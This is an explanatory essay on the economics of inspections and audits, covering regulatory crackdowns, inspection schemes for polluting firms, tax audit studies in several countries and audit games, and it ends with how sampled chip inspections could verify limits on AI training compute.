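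People may instead overreact to recent news. Convictions in the period after a crackdown can help tell these explanations apart. If people merely overestimate an unchanged chance of detection, they offend less and convictions must fall, whereas convictions may rise if inspections are more frequent. During a six-month police crackdown in the Georgetown area of Washington, arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly, which doesn't fit a pure overreaction. Residents still believed that offenders ran a higher risk at least a month after the crackdown ended.

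The 2017 version also considers whether a regulator should publish its inspections as well as its convictions. If inspections are frequent enough, publishing them increases offending in the long run. Firms offend more when they can see that the regulator has been idle. Publication also prevents the regulator from building up a period of unnoticed inspections that might lead to a conviction later.

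### One inspector and two firms

An agency with more firms than inspectors also has to decide which to visit next. In Solan and Zhao's model, one inspector can check at most one of two firms per period. A firm that violates gains 1 if it is not inspected and loses 0.7 if it is. To deter a firm that thinks only about the present, the chance of inspection must be at least 1/1.7, or 59%. Deterring two such firms would require 1.18 inspections per period, so the inspector could deter only one.

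If the firms care about the future, the inspector can do much better by promising to reward good behaviour with a period without inspection, in which a firm can violate safely. The prospect of one unpunished violation in the distant future can induce a firm to comply in many earlier periods.

Under the best plan, the two firms start by competing for tokens, which represent a claim on future rewards. The inspector first visits one of the firms, choosing each with probability 0.5. The visited firm gains tokens if it has complied, and the other firm loses some. The inspector then visits the firm with more tokens less often, because that firm has more to lose. If the inspector catches a firm violating, it inspects that firm every time from then on.

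With δ = 0.9, each firm's expected future profit is 0.18 at the start. A firm that violates in the first period has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 0.7, for an average of 0.15. If it complies and the inspector visits, its expected future profit rises to 0.33. That increased profit is also worth 0.15 after discounting by one period and multiplying by the 50% chance of a visit, so the firm has no reason to violate. If the inspector visits the same firm three times in a row, its expected profit rises to 0.75 and the other firm's falls to zero.

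Once one firm has no tokens left, the inspector visits it with probability 59% in every period and visits the other firm with probability 41%. The 59% chance is enough to deter the first firm without any reward. After its next inspection, the other firm enters a repeating cycle in which it complies for a fixed number of periods and then gets one free violation.

The inspector rewards only firms that it has found complying. It learns nothing about a firm it doesn't visit, so it would treat that firm the same whether or not the firm had complied, and rewarding it would not encourage compliance. A firm therefore loses tokens when the inspector goes elsewhere, though this seems unfair.

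Under this plan, the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted, is 0.36. Solan and Zhao calculate 7.456 for the best scheme with Greenberg's three groups, and permanently deterring one firm while ignoring the other gives 10. But the plan relies on the inspector committing to it and never making a mistake. After a single false accusation, the inspector would have to spend every later visit on an innocent firm, leaving the other free to violate forever. Solan and Zhao leave errors, larger numbers of firms and firms with different gains as open problems.

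### Harrington's scheme in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan tested whether people respond to the threat of being put in the strict group. In their experiment, 114 undergraduates at Purdue University each made 61 decisions to comply or violate. The students faced the inspection probabilities and fines in the first table, with different compliance costs and chances of getting out of the strict group. After each period, the same conditions had a 90% chance of continuing, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9.

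In the lenient group, students violated between 73% and 93% of the time in the conditions where the model predicts that they always would. The strict group gave a better test of leverage:

| Compliance cost | Chance u of release after a clean inspection | Predicted violation rate, strict group | Observed violation rate, strict group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0% | 18% |
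| 200 | 0.1 | 100% | 49% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 0.1 | 100% | 81% |
| 375 | 0.9 | 100% | 64% |

A better chance of release reduced violations at every cost. At a cost of 200, the model predicts a fall from 100% to zero, but violations fell only from 49% to 37%. At a cost of 375, they fell by 17 points, though the model predicts no change. The difference at 200 is larger in the later rounds, when students had more practice.

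Cason and Gangadharan explain these results with a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option but make more mistakes when the options are worth nearly the same. They estimated that risk aversion played no role in the students' compliance. The cheapest version of a scheme like Harrington's leaves firms in the strict group almost indifferent between complying and violating, which is when mistakes are most common. An agency that wants reliable compliance should therefore make the incentive stronger than the theory requires.

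The students knew all the probabilities and could lose only a few dollars, so the experiment can't show whether real firms understand the rules they face. Its results do agree with other laboratory work. Clark and colleagues (2004) ran a similar experiment with neutral labels in place of "comply" and "violate", and found compliance rates of 12% in the lenient group and 75% in the strict one. Cason and Gangadharan found 11% and 63% in their closest comparison.

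### Inspections in Gujarat and the United States

Field data are harder to interpret because agencies choose whom to inspect. If dirty factories receive more visits, inspections can appear to cause pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized trial in Gujarat, India, that avoided this problem. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random.

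The plants that received more inspections improved their compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. They then used the results to estimate a model of how the regulator normally picks plants. Half of the plants received less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model, discretionary inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

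This doesn't contradict the case for unpredictable inspections, because a regulator can visit suspicious plants more often and still keep the dates secret. But the trial does show that doubling p doesn't necessarily double deterrence. If a regulator punishes only the worst violators, extra visits to ordinary plants hardly change what those plants expect to pay. Firms may also respond to inspections by hiding more. Heyes describes a model in which firms can build clean dummy areas to show inspectors. More frequent inspections encourage this, while more thorough ones discourage it, so an agency may do better with fewer but more thorough visits.

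The Gujarat trial tested additional inspections but not the threat of stricter treatment after an offence. Cason and Gangadharan cite US evidence on such treatment from a 1998 study by Eric Helland, who found that pulp and paper mills caught in a violation were inspected more often for the next one or two quarters, much as in Harrington's model. A 2004 study of Canadian petroleum storage sites by Heather Eckert found that inspections deterred later violations, but only a little.

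Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the value of such escalation. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a high priority violator, which exposes it to closer scrutiny and larger fines. The plant can leave this status by investing in cleaner equipment. Escalation gives a first offender time to fix the problem before facing a large fine, and the prospect of that fine gives it a reason to do so.

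They used data on plants' investments, violations and fines to estimate how costly plants find each of these and the designation itself. They then simulated a system in which fines don't depend on a plant's record, and found that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. No agency has tested this by abolishing escalation, so the figure depends on the model's assumption that plants look ahead and weigh future costs. The Purdue students did this only partly, though a company with lawyers and engineers may do it better.

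Regulators can extend the same threat across a whole company. In Texas, a firm's record at one plant can affect how the state treats its other plants. Data on 7,379 Texas plants from 2012 to 2020 suggest that this link improves enforcement, and that much of the benefit comes from giving the firm more to lose from each violation, rather than from what one plant's record reveals about another. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes grouping firms by whether they have adopted cleaner technology as well as by their past compliance. This would reward a lasting change that inspectors can see, whereas a clean inspection may reflect only how the plant was running that day.

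## Tax audits that check some returns and some items

A tax authority receives far more returns than it can audit, and it seldom checks every item in those it does. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, estimates that individuals underreported their taxes by an average of $278 billion a year between 2014 and 2016, or 16.7% of what they owed. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) describes how IRS audits have become narrower. In the 1990s, the IRS carried out more than 80% of its audits of individuals in person, but by 2023 it carried out about 85% by post. These correspondence audits cover fewer issues and cost $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit.

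### Opening more returns or checking more items

Let p be the chance that the authority opens a return. The return has n items, of which the auditor examines m at random, and examining a false item exposes it with probability d. If one item is false, the chance of catching it is

p·d·m/n.

With p = 0.02, n = 20, m = 8 and d = 0.8, this is 0.64%. The authority could double it by opening twice as many returns or by checking twice as many items in each.

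The better option depends on how many items a person falsifies. Once the auditor has opened the return, the chance of finding a single false item is 32%. If five items are false, the sampling calculation used for nuclear material gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. Checking all 20 items would raise the 32% to 80%, but the 88% is already high. Thorough audits are therefore most useful against people who falsify one item. The authority does better to open more returns when people cheat throughout the return, and the IRS can conduct 11 correspondence audits for the price of one face-to-face audit. But this reasoning assumes that the auditor picks items at random. If people know which issues correspondence audits usually cover, they can cheat on others.

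### A false entry that stays for years

Suppose the authority opens the same return every year and the false entry stays in it. Each audit misses the entry with probability 1 − d·m/n, so the chance of finding it within c yearly cycles is

1 − (1 − d·m/n)^c.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the same formula in its example of a firm's 20 controls. The formula assumes a fresh random sample each year, independent chances of recognizing the fault, and a fault that persists. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

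| How the audits work | One cycle | Three cycles | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random sample each year | 32% | 69% | 98% |
| The same eight items each year | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Fresh sample, but the auditor can never recognize one fault in five | 32% | 63% | 80% |
| The evader knows the sample in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor might instead rotate through the items, so that three audits cover all 20. This raises the three-year chance of detection to 83% if the fault stays in the same item. But an evader who sees which eight items the auditor checked this year can move the fault into one of them and be safe next year.

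Moving the false entry each year doesn't lower the yearly chance of detection if the auditor draws a new sample each time, because every item is equally likely to be sampled. The auditor still has a 69% chance of catching the evader at least once in three years. But each year's false entry now has only a 32% chance of being found, and finding one doesn't expose the others.

Suppose the false entry saves 10 a year, the penalty is 50, and the evader stops once caught. The evader expects to gain 21 and lose 34 over three years, compared with 10 and 16 in a single year, which is the same ratio. Repeated audits make the auditor more likely to catch the evader, but they don't strengthen deterrence on their own, because the gain also accumulates. Deterrence is stronger if the auditor can impose a penalty of 50 for every year in which the entry appeared, which raises the expected three-year loss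 from 34 to 60. An evader who moves the false entry to a different item each year avoids this increase unless the auditor reopens the old returns.

### Auditing low reports

So far the authority has opened returns at random, but it can also use what a return contains to decide whether to audit it. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models an authority that commits to an audit rule before firms report their profits. A firm caught underreporting pays π times the tax it evaded, including the tax itself. If the authority audits with probability p and audits always find the truth, honesty is worth at least as much as evasion when p·π ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1/π. This is the forfeiture version of the deterrence condition, with a penalty proportional to the gain.

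Suppose 100 firms have profits spread evenly between 0 and 100, the tax rate is 20%, and π is 2. The firms owe 1,000 in total. Deterring all of them would take 50 audits, but the authority can carry out only 20. If it chooses firms at random, each faces a 20% chance of an audit, which is too low to deter anyone, so every firm reports zero. If it audits half of the firms that report less than 40 and none of the others, firms with profits below 40 report honestly and the rest report exactly 40.

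| | 20 random audits | 20 audits of reports below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that firms pay on their reports | 0 | 640 |
| Payments after audits | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 640 |

The targeted audits never find any evasion, because the authority audits only honest firms, while all the evaders report 40 and are not audited. Once the reports are in, the authority would rather audit the firms that reported 40, so the plan works only if the authority is committed to it. The plan also favours firms with higher profits. A firm with a profit of 30 pays 20% of it in tax, while a firm with a profit of 100 pays 8%.

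If audits detect underreporting only 80% of the time, the authority has to audit 62.5% of low reports instead of 50%. With the same budget, it must then lower the cutoff from 40 to 32.

The best cutoff depends on how many firms lie above it. Raising it from 40 to 41 adds one firm to the audited range, which takes half an audit on average, and makes about 60 other firms pay 0.2 more each. Raising it from 80 to 81 takes the same amount of auditing but affects only about 20 firms. An authority with several classes of firms should therefore set the cutoffs so that the last audit brings in the same amount in each class. When the tax is steeply progressive, the gain from raising the cutoff can instead grow as the cutoff rises. The authority then does best to audit some classes over the whole range and exempt others from profit audits.

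Separate cutoffs create a new way to cheat, because firms usually classify themselves. Suppose the cutoff is 30 for firms that claim a research deduction and 50 for ordinary firms. An ordinary firm with a profit of 80 would pay 10 by reporting 50. If it also claims to do research, it can report 30 and pay 6. To prevent this, the authority has to check the classification of self-declared research firms that report between 30 and 50. Hämäläinen and colleagues find that using self-declared classifications without checking them can be worse than ignoring them. They also suggest judging whether the checks work by where firms cluster. Clusters at a profit cutoff are normal even under the best policy, but clusters around the thresholds of a classification suggest that firms are manipulating it.

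Random audits remain useful for finding out who cheats, since an authority that audits only suspicious returns learns little about the rest. Its idea of what looks suspicious may also become outdated as taxpayers adapt.

### Many targets and costly punishment

In the tax model, the penalty is fixed and the authority chooses only whom to audit. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), the auditor also chooses the penalty. The main example is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without a good reason. There are n targets, and the hospital can audit only one. It announces the probability of auditing each target and the size of the penalty, and an employee then picks the most profitable target. The threat of heavy fines harms the hospital even if it never punishes anyone, because it creates a fearful workplace and lowers productivity.

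If a caught employee keeps the gain, violating target i is worth g_i − p_i·F, where g_i is the gain from that target and p_i is its audit probability. At the optimum, each target the employee does not attack is either as profitable to attack as the one he does, or is not audited. Audits of a minor target are wasted while a major one is more profitable even with audits.

Suppose there are three targets, with gains of 10, 6 and 2. The hospital loses 10 if outsiders expose a violation and 4 if its own audit finds it first. It also loses 0.2 for each unit of penalty. If several targets are equally profitable, the employee picks the one the hospital prefers. If no violation is profitable, the employee complies.

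| Penalty F | Audit probabilities for gains of 10, 6 and 2 | Employee's best profit | Hospital's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 3 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 0.62, 0.33, 0.05 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 18 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0 | 3.6 |

A moderate penalty is the worst choice. It makes the largest target less attractive, so the hospital has to spread its audits over the others, but it doesn't stop the violations. The hospital should choose a penalty of 18, which deters all violations. If each unit of penalty cost 0.25 instead of 0.2, full deterrence would cost 4.5, and the hospital would do better to punish no one and always audit the largest target.

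The hospital can't find the best penalty by adjusting it in small steps until the results stop improving, because the loss can rise and fall again as the penalty increases. The problem is also hard to solve directly, because the penalty and the audit probabilities multiply each other. Blocki and colleagues order the targets by the employee's gain, work out which ones receive no audits, and solve the simpler problem that remains. Their algorithm comes as close to the best policy as the user wants, in time polynomial in the number of targets.

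The case for making a penalty as large as possible depends partly on the penalty's cost. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that if the law punishes only people who are at fault, and the threat makes everyone comply, no one is punished, so even prison costs society nothing. That argument fails in the hospital, where the threat is costly even if everyone complies.

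### Audits and warning letters in Denmark

These models assume that people respond to the chance of an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Because the assignment was random, the audits and letters must have caused any systematic difference in later reports.

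The audits found evasion close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties.

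This fits the deterrence condition if we apply it to each item instead of to the taxpayer. When an employer reports a salary, a computer can compare that figure with the one on the tax return, so p·d is close to 1 even if no auditor opens the return, and a letter can hardly raise it. For cash from a private customer, p·d is small, and a letter that promises an audit raises it a lot.

Higher marginal tax rates slightly increased evasion of self-reported income. The simplest model predicts no effect when the fine is proportional to the evaded tax, because a higher rate raises the gain and the fine equally.

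Measured evasion includes only what auditors found. Auditors are most likely to miss income that left no record, so true evasion of self-reported income was probably higher than measured.

### What people do after an audit

In the standard model of tax evasion, people know the audit rate, the penalty and their own income, so they learn nothing from an audit and it shouldn't change what they report next year. Beer and colleagues explain that the prediction changes once people are uncertain. An audit may convince them that another is likely, or that the authority won't come back soon. Researchers call the second belief the bomb-crater effect, after the idea that a second bomb won't land in the same crater. Laboratory experiments have found this effect.

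Field studies mostly find that audits increase later reporting. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied random audits of more than 53,000 tax returns in the United Kingdom. Audits raised reported tax for five years, and the effect lasted longer for more stable sources of income. Changes in later reports brought in 60–65% of the total revenue from the audits.

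The effect appears to be larger in the United States. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) also used random audits and found that changes in taxpayers' later reporting bring in at least three times the revenue of the initial audit. They estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. A tax authority that counts only what its auditors collect would therefore carry out too few audits.

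The response also depends on what the auditor finds. In the British study, only people whose returns contained errors changed their reporting. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (2021) reports a lasting rise in reported income in Italy, but no rise when the audit assessed no additional income. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance*, estimate that self-employed Americans who had to pay more after an audit reported 64% more taxable income in the first year after it. Reported income could fall when the audit found nothing.

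Honest people have nothing to correct, so their reports don't rise. A fall is more worrying because it may mean that evaders have learned how little auditors detect. Suppose an evader thinks the auditor is equally likely to be good, with d = 0.9, or poor, with d = 0.3. The expected d is 0.6. If the auditor examines the false entry and misses it, the evader should lower the probability that the auditor is good from 50% to 12.5%, and the expected d falls to 0.375. With g = 10 and F = 50, the audit probability needed for deterrence rises from 0.33 to 0.53, so a superficial audit can leave the evader harder to deter than no audit would.

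Correspondence audits may carry this risk. Beer and colleagues studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Over 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return, and almost 14,000 had a correspondence audit. The study matched audited people with unaudited ones on more than 200 variables, including the risk scores the IRS uses to select returns.

| Type of audit | Started before the next return | Started after the next return |
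|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Reported tax rose by 42% on average over two years | Rose by about 21% |
| Correspondence | Fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Rose by 26% in the first year |

Many people don't take correspondence audits seriously. In a survey of people who had undergone one, most said they had never been audited, and 40% of recipients don't reply to the letters. But this can't be the whole explanation, since correspondence audits that started later worked about as well as face-to-face ones. The kinds of issues they covered didn't explain the difference either. The IRS may also have chosen people who differed in ways the data don't show, which matching can't correct for but random audits avoid.

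Rouse's *Better Service, Better Data, Smarter Audits* reports more recent estimates from a conference held by the IRS and the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. Justin Nave of the research organization MITRE found that audits led people to report about $1,000 more in tax in each of the next four years. Tom Hertz of the IRS found that automated notices of a mismatch between a return and third-party records had no apparent effect on later reports. People who get a notice learn that the IRS can compare records, which they may already know, but learn nothing about its ability to find cash income.

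### Why people pay when the penalty looks too small

By the IRS's own estimate, Americans pay more than four-fifths of the income tax they owe. Yet under the deterrence condition with forfeiture, everyone should cheat if evading 100 in tax carries a 1% chance of having to repay it with a fine of 50. The chance would have to be at least 67% to deter them.

Risk aversion explains very little of this. For someone with an income of 1,000 and logarithmic utility, a common way to model risk aversion, the required chance falls only from 67% to 65%. The changes in people's reports after audits and letters show that many don't know the risk of an audit precisely. They may overestimate it, but they would have to believe it was 67 times its actual level.

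Third-party reporting is a better explanation, and the Danish experiment supports it directly. An average audit rate of 1% is a poor guide to the risk of hiding a salary that the employer has already reported. It can also be misleading for self-reported income if the authority targets suspicious returns. In the example with 100 firms, the authority audits 20% of firms on average, but a firm that reports less than 40 faces a 50% chance of an audit. A person who is caught can also lose more than the fine if the authority reopens earlier returns or audits them more often afterwards.

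The main rival explanation is honesty, which economists call tax morale. If most people paid out of honesty alone, they would evade about as little on income they report themselves as on income someone else reports, but in Denmark they evaded much more on the income they reported themselves. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people who earn mostly self-reported income may be less honest than employees to begin with. The letters were sent at random, however, so such differences can't explain why they raised reported income. Honesty may still explain why people report as much of their self-reported income as they do, since many don't evade tax even on that income.

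Some underreporting is also accidental. Lucas Goodman of the US Treasury, whose work Rouse describes, found that people who changed jobs or moved house may be more likely to underreport their wages, perhaps because they never received the form from their employer. An audit that corrects a misunderstanding could lead people to report more income later without making them more afraid of being caught. Clear instructions or a pre-filled return might then do the same for less money, but someone who hides cash on purpose would ignore them.

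## AI training and the inspection of a sample of chips

Danish taxpayers can hardly hide a salary, because their employers report it too. No outsider keeps a comparable record of what an AI company's computers are doing. A data centre that trains a model to help doctors looks the same from outside as one that trains a model for cyberattacks, since both use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to create the missing record. Chips would log traces of their own activity, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check the logs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

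### Why inspectors might look at chips

A training run adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, step by step to fit a large set of data. Computer scientists measure the amount of computation in a run by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The total is a rough guide to what the finished model can do, so a rule might ban runs above some limit or require approval for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them ban runs above a limit, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

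Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, number and revisit, whereas code and data are easy to copy and move. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In 2023, Shavit estimated that fewer than two dozen plants had the technology to make these chips. The proposal excludes gaming cards and other consumer hardware, so inspectors would have no reason to enter people's homes.

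Inspecting chips is useful only while the most dangerous models need large training runs on specialized chips, and Shavit acknowledged that researchers disagree about how long that will last. A rule on training also can't control a model that already exists, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

### From a snapshot to an inspection

The record starts with the chip's built-in control software, which interrupts the chip's work at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. The moments are random for the same reason that visits are. Each copy is called a weight snapshot, and because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, it contains only a fragment of the model. The developer keeps the snapshot, while the software stores a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot, where the developer can't change it. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but altered weights would give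 a different hash, so the developer can't later present a different snapshot as the original.

A fragment of a model doesn't show how the developer trained it, so the developer also keeps a training transcript. The transcript contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals. For every snapshot that an inspector finds, the developer has to produce a transcript of the run that produced it, even if the run was small, because the fragment alone doesn't show the run's size.

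The inspector checks a transcript by repeating parts of the training and comparing the results. Shavit proposed doing this on computers that both sides trust and have no outside connection, so that the inspector learns whether the run followed the rule without seeing the model or the data. Inspectors can also use transcripts to check compliance with rules about things other than size, such as a ban on certain training data or a limit on the finished model's test scores.

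The inspector needs to know which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit suggested a register that begins at the factory. Each chip would have a permanent number, and whoever holds the chip would be responsible for it until it reaches its final owner, who would report any later sale or damage. No single government could run such a register worldwide, so a group of governments would have to do it, much as the IAEA inspects on behalf of its members.

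Finally, the inspector draws chips at random from the register and either visits them or has them sent to a neutral site. The inspector confirms each chip's number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A developer who refuses an inspection falls under suspicion, as in a financial audit.

In 2023, the weakest part of this plan was the check on transcripts. The available methods relied on rules of thumb, and researchers had already shown that some could accept a false transcript. Shavit described what a better method would have to achieve and left finding one as an open problem. The sampling calculation assumes this problem is solved.

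### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation, so the inspector needs to find only one chip that took part and logged a snapshot. The calculation resembles the one for falsified containers of nuclear material. With the target probability written as P, to distinguish it from the inspection probability p, Shavit's formula is

s = [ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − (H/(a·T·C))·(1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · T_m/T.

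| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| P | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Limit on the size of a run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
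| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The value of a is for the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A run of this size takes H/a, or about 115,000 chip-days, so 314 chips, or 0.314% of the owner's stock, could complete it in a year. If a chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip therefore finds evidence with probability 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. The inspector needs 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 in each monitoring period, to reduce the chance of finding no evidence to 10%.

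Shavit's table also gives 771, but its caption sets T at 30 days instead of 365. With that value, the developer would need about 3,800 chips, and the formula gives 62 inspections in the month, or 758 a year. The figure of 771 matches a year-long run with monthly monitoring, so the 30 days in the caption probably refers to the monitoring period. The two annual figures differ by less than 2% because a shorter run uses more chips but leaves the inspector less time to find one of them.

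The owner's 100,000 chips could complete about 318 runs of this size in a year, and the inspector needs about 2.4 inspections for each, which gives the number above. Halving the size of the forbidden run or doubling the owner's computing power therefore doubles the number of inspections needed. The same pattern holds in the other rows of Shavit's table, and the next table gives a selection of its rows.

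| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with a trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

A snapshot from the first H operations does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at that limit. The 90% figure therefore applies to a run that reaches twice the limit, in which only snapshots from the second half are evidence of a violation. Shavit thought smaller violations might matter less, since models improve slowly as developers add computing power.

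The formula also assumes that every chip works at full speed. If a real training run achieved 40% of that speed, it would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 308 inspections would be enough.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed to monitor chips worldwide. He assumed there were 10 million chips, more than five times the stock of 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

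### The same calculation with today's chips

Companies have bought far more chips since 2023, which increases the number of inspections, but the largest training runs have also grown, which reduces it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips, using data from the research organization Epoch AI. The figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing each chip's peak speed with an H100's. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times as much as the run in Shavit's example.

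With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives:

| Size of run to catch | H100s needed to complete it in a year | Inspections a year worldwide | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 1.54 million | About 1,540 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 154,000 | About 154 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,900 | 3,100 | About 3 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 31,700 | 1,540 | About 2 |

The second row is lower than Shavit's 232 inspectors because his 10 million fast chips had the computing power of 30 million H100s, which is more than the world has so far by the figure used here. The number of physical chips doesn't matter in itself. If an owner replaced every two chips with one twice as fast, the stock and the number of chips in the forbidden run would both halve, and the inspector would need the same number of inspections.

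These figures are rough. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Shavit also used the H100's speed for 16-bit calculations, but Epoch AI reports that major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which chips typically process twice as fast. At that speed, a run of a given size needs half as many chips, so catching it takes twice as many inspections.

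Individual owners also have more chips than before. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind could use 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a stock that size, detecting a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7,600 to 19,000 inspections a year, compared with 771 for the owner in Shavit's example.

Whether the burden grows from here depends mainly on the limit. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The computing power that goes into the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continued, the number of inspections would change as follows:

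| Limit on training runs | With 20.2 million H100-equivalents | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rises fivefold a year | 3,100 | 1,600 | 830 |
| Stays at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,100 | 8,000 | 21,000 |
| Stays at 10²⁵ FLOP | 154,000 | 400,000 | 1.04 million |

A rule that covers only the very largest training runs gets easier to check each year, which suits a government that worries about unfamiliar abilities in each new generation of models. If the government worries about one particular ability instead, it has to keep lowering the limit, because better training methods let developers reach that ability with less computing power. The number of inspections then grows faster than in the last row.

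More inspections also mean more mistakes. Shavit required only that a check accept a true transcript with high probability, so a check could meet that standard and still reject some true transcripts. If inspectors checked one transcript for each of 154,000 chips a year and the method wrongly rejected one true transcript in 1,000, honest developers would face about 154 false alarms a year.

### What later proposals keep and change

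Of the eight later proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven retain the register of where chips are and seven retain the on-site inspectors. Only three include re-running declared work, which is how Shavit would check transcripts, and four include some form of cryptographic proof of training.

A register looks more practical than it might have in 2023, because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners, though it had no power to demand records. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

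Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers train on chips rented from cloud companies. An inspector can therefore use a register of owners to find a chip, but not to learn whose model was on it, and has to get the transcript from the customer. Even well-designed random sampling covers only the chips the inspector knows about.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Each data centre would then keep records of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check some of these records to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. In Shavit's approach, inspectors instead look for a trace of the violation itself. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how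 fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that the chips can run models to answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a large model together.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats logs on the chip as one of six layers of verification. Two others use devices outside the chip, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things such as power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Owners could add some versions of the outside devices to existing chips that lack the security features for trustworthy logs, which would solve a problem that Shavit raised. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but it's unclear how well they would work.

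*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, departs furthest from sampling. Countries could keep using AI chips for existing services, but only under supervision, and might have to limit the chips' speed or connections. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a similar system technically sufficient. Every chip would sit in a facility monitored by cameras, sensors and inspectors, and the operator would switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

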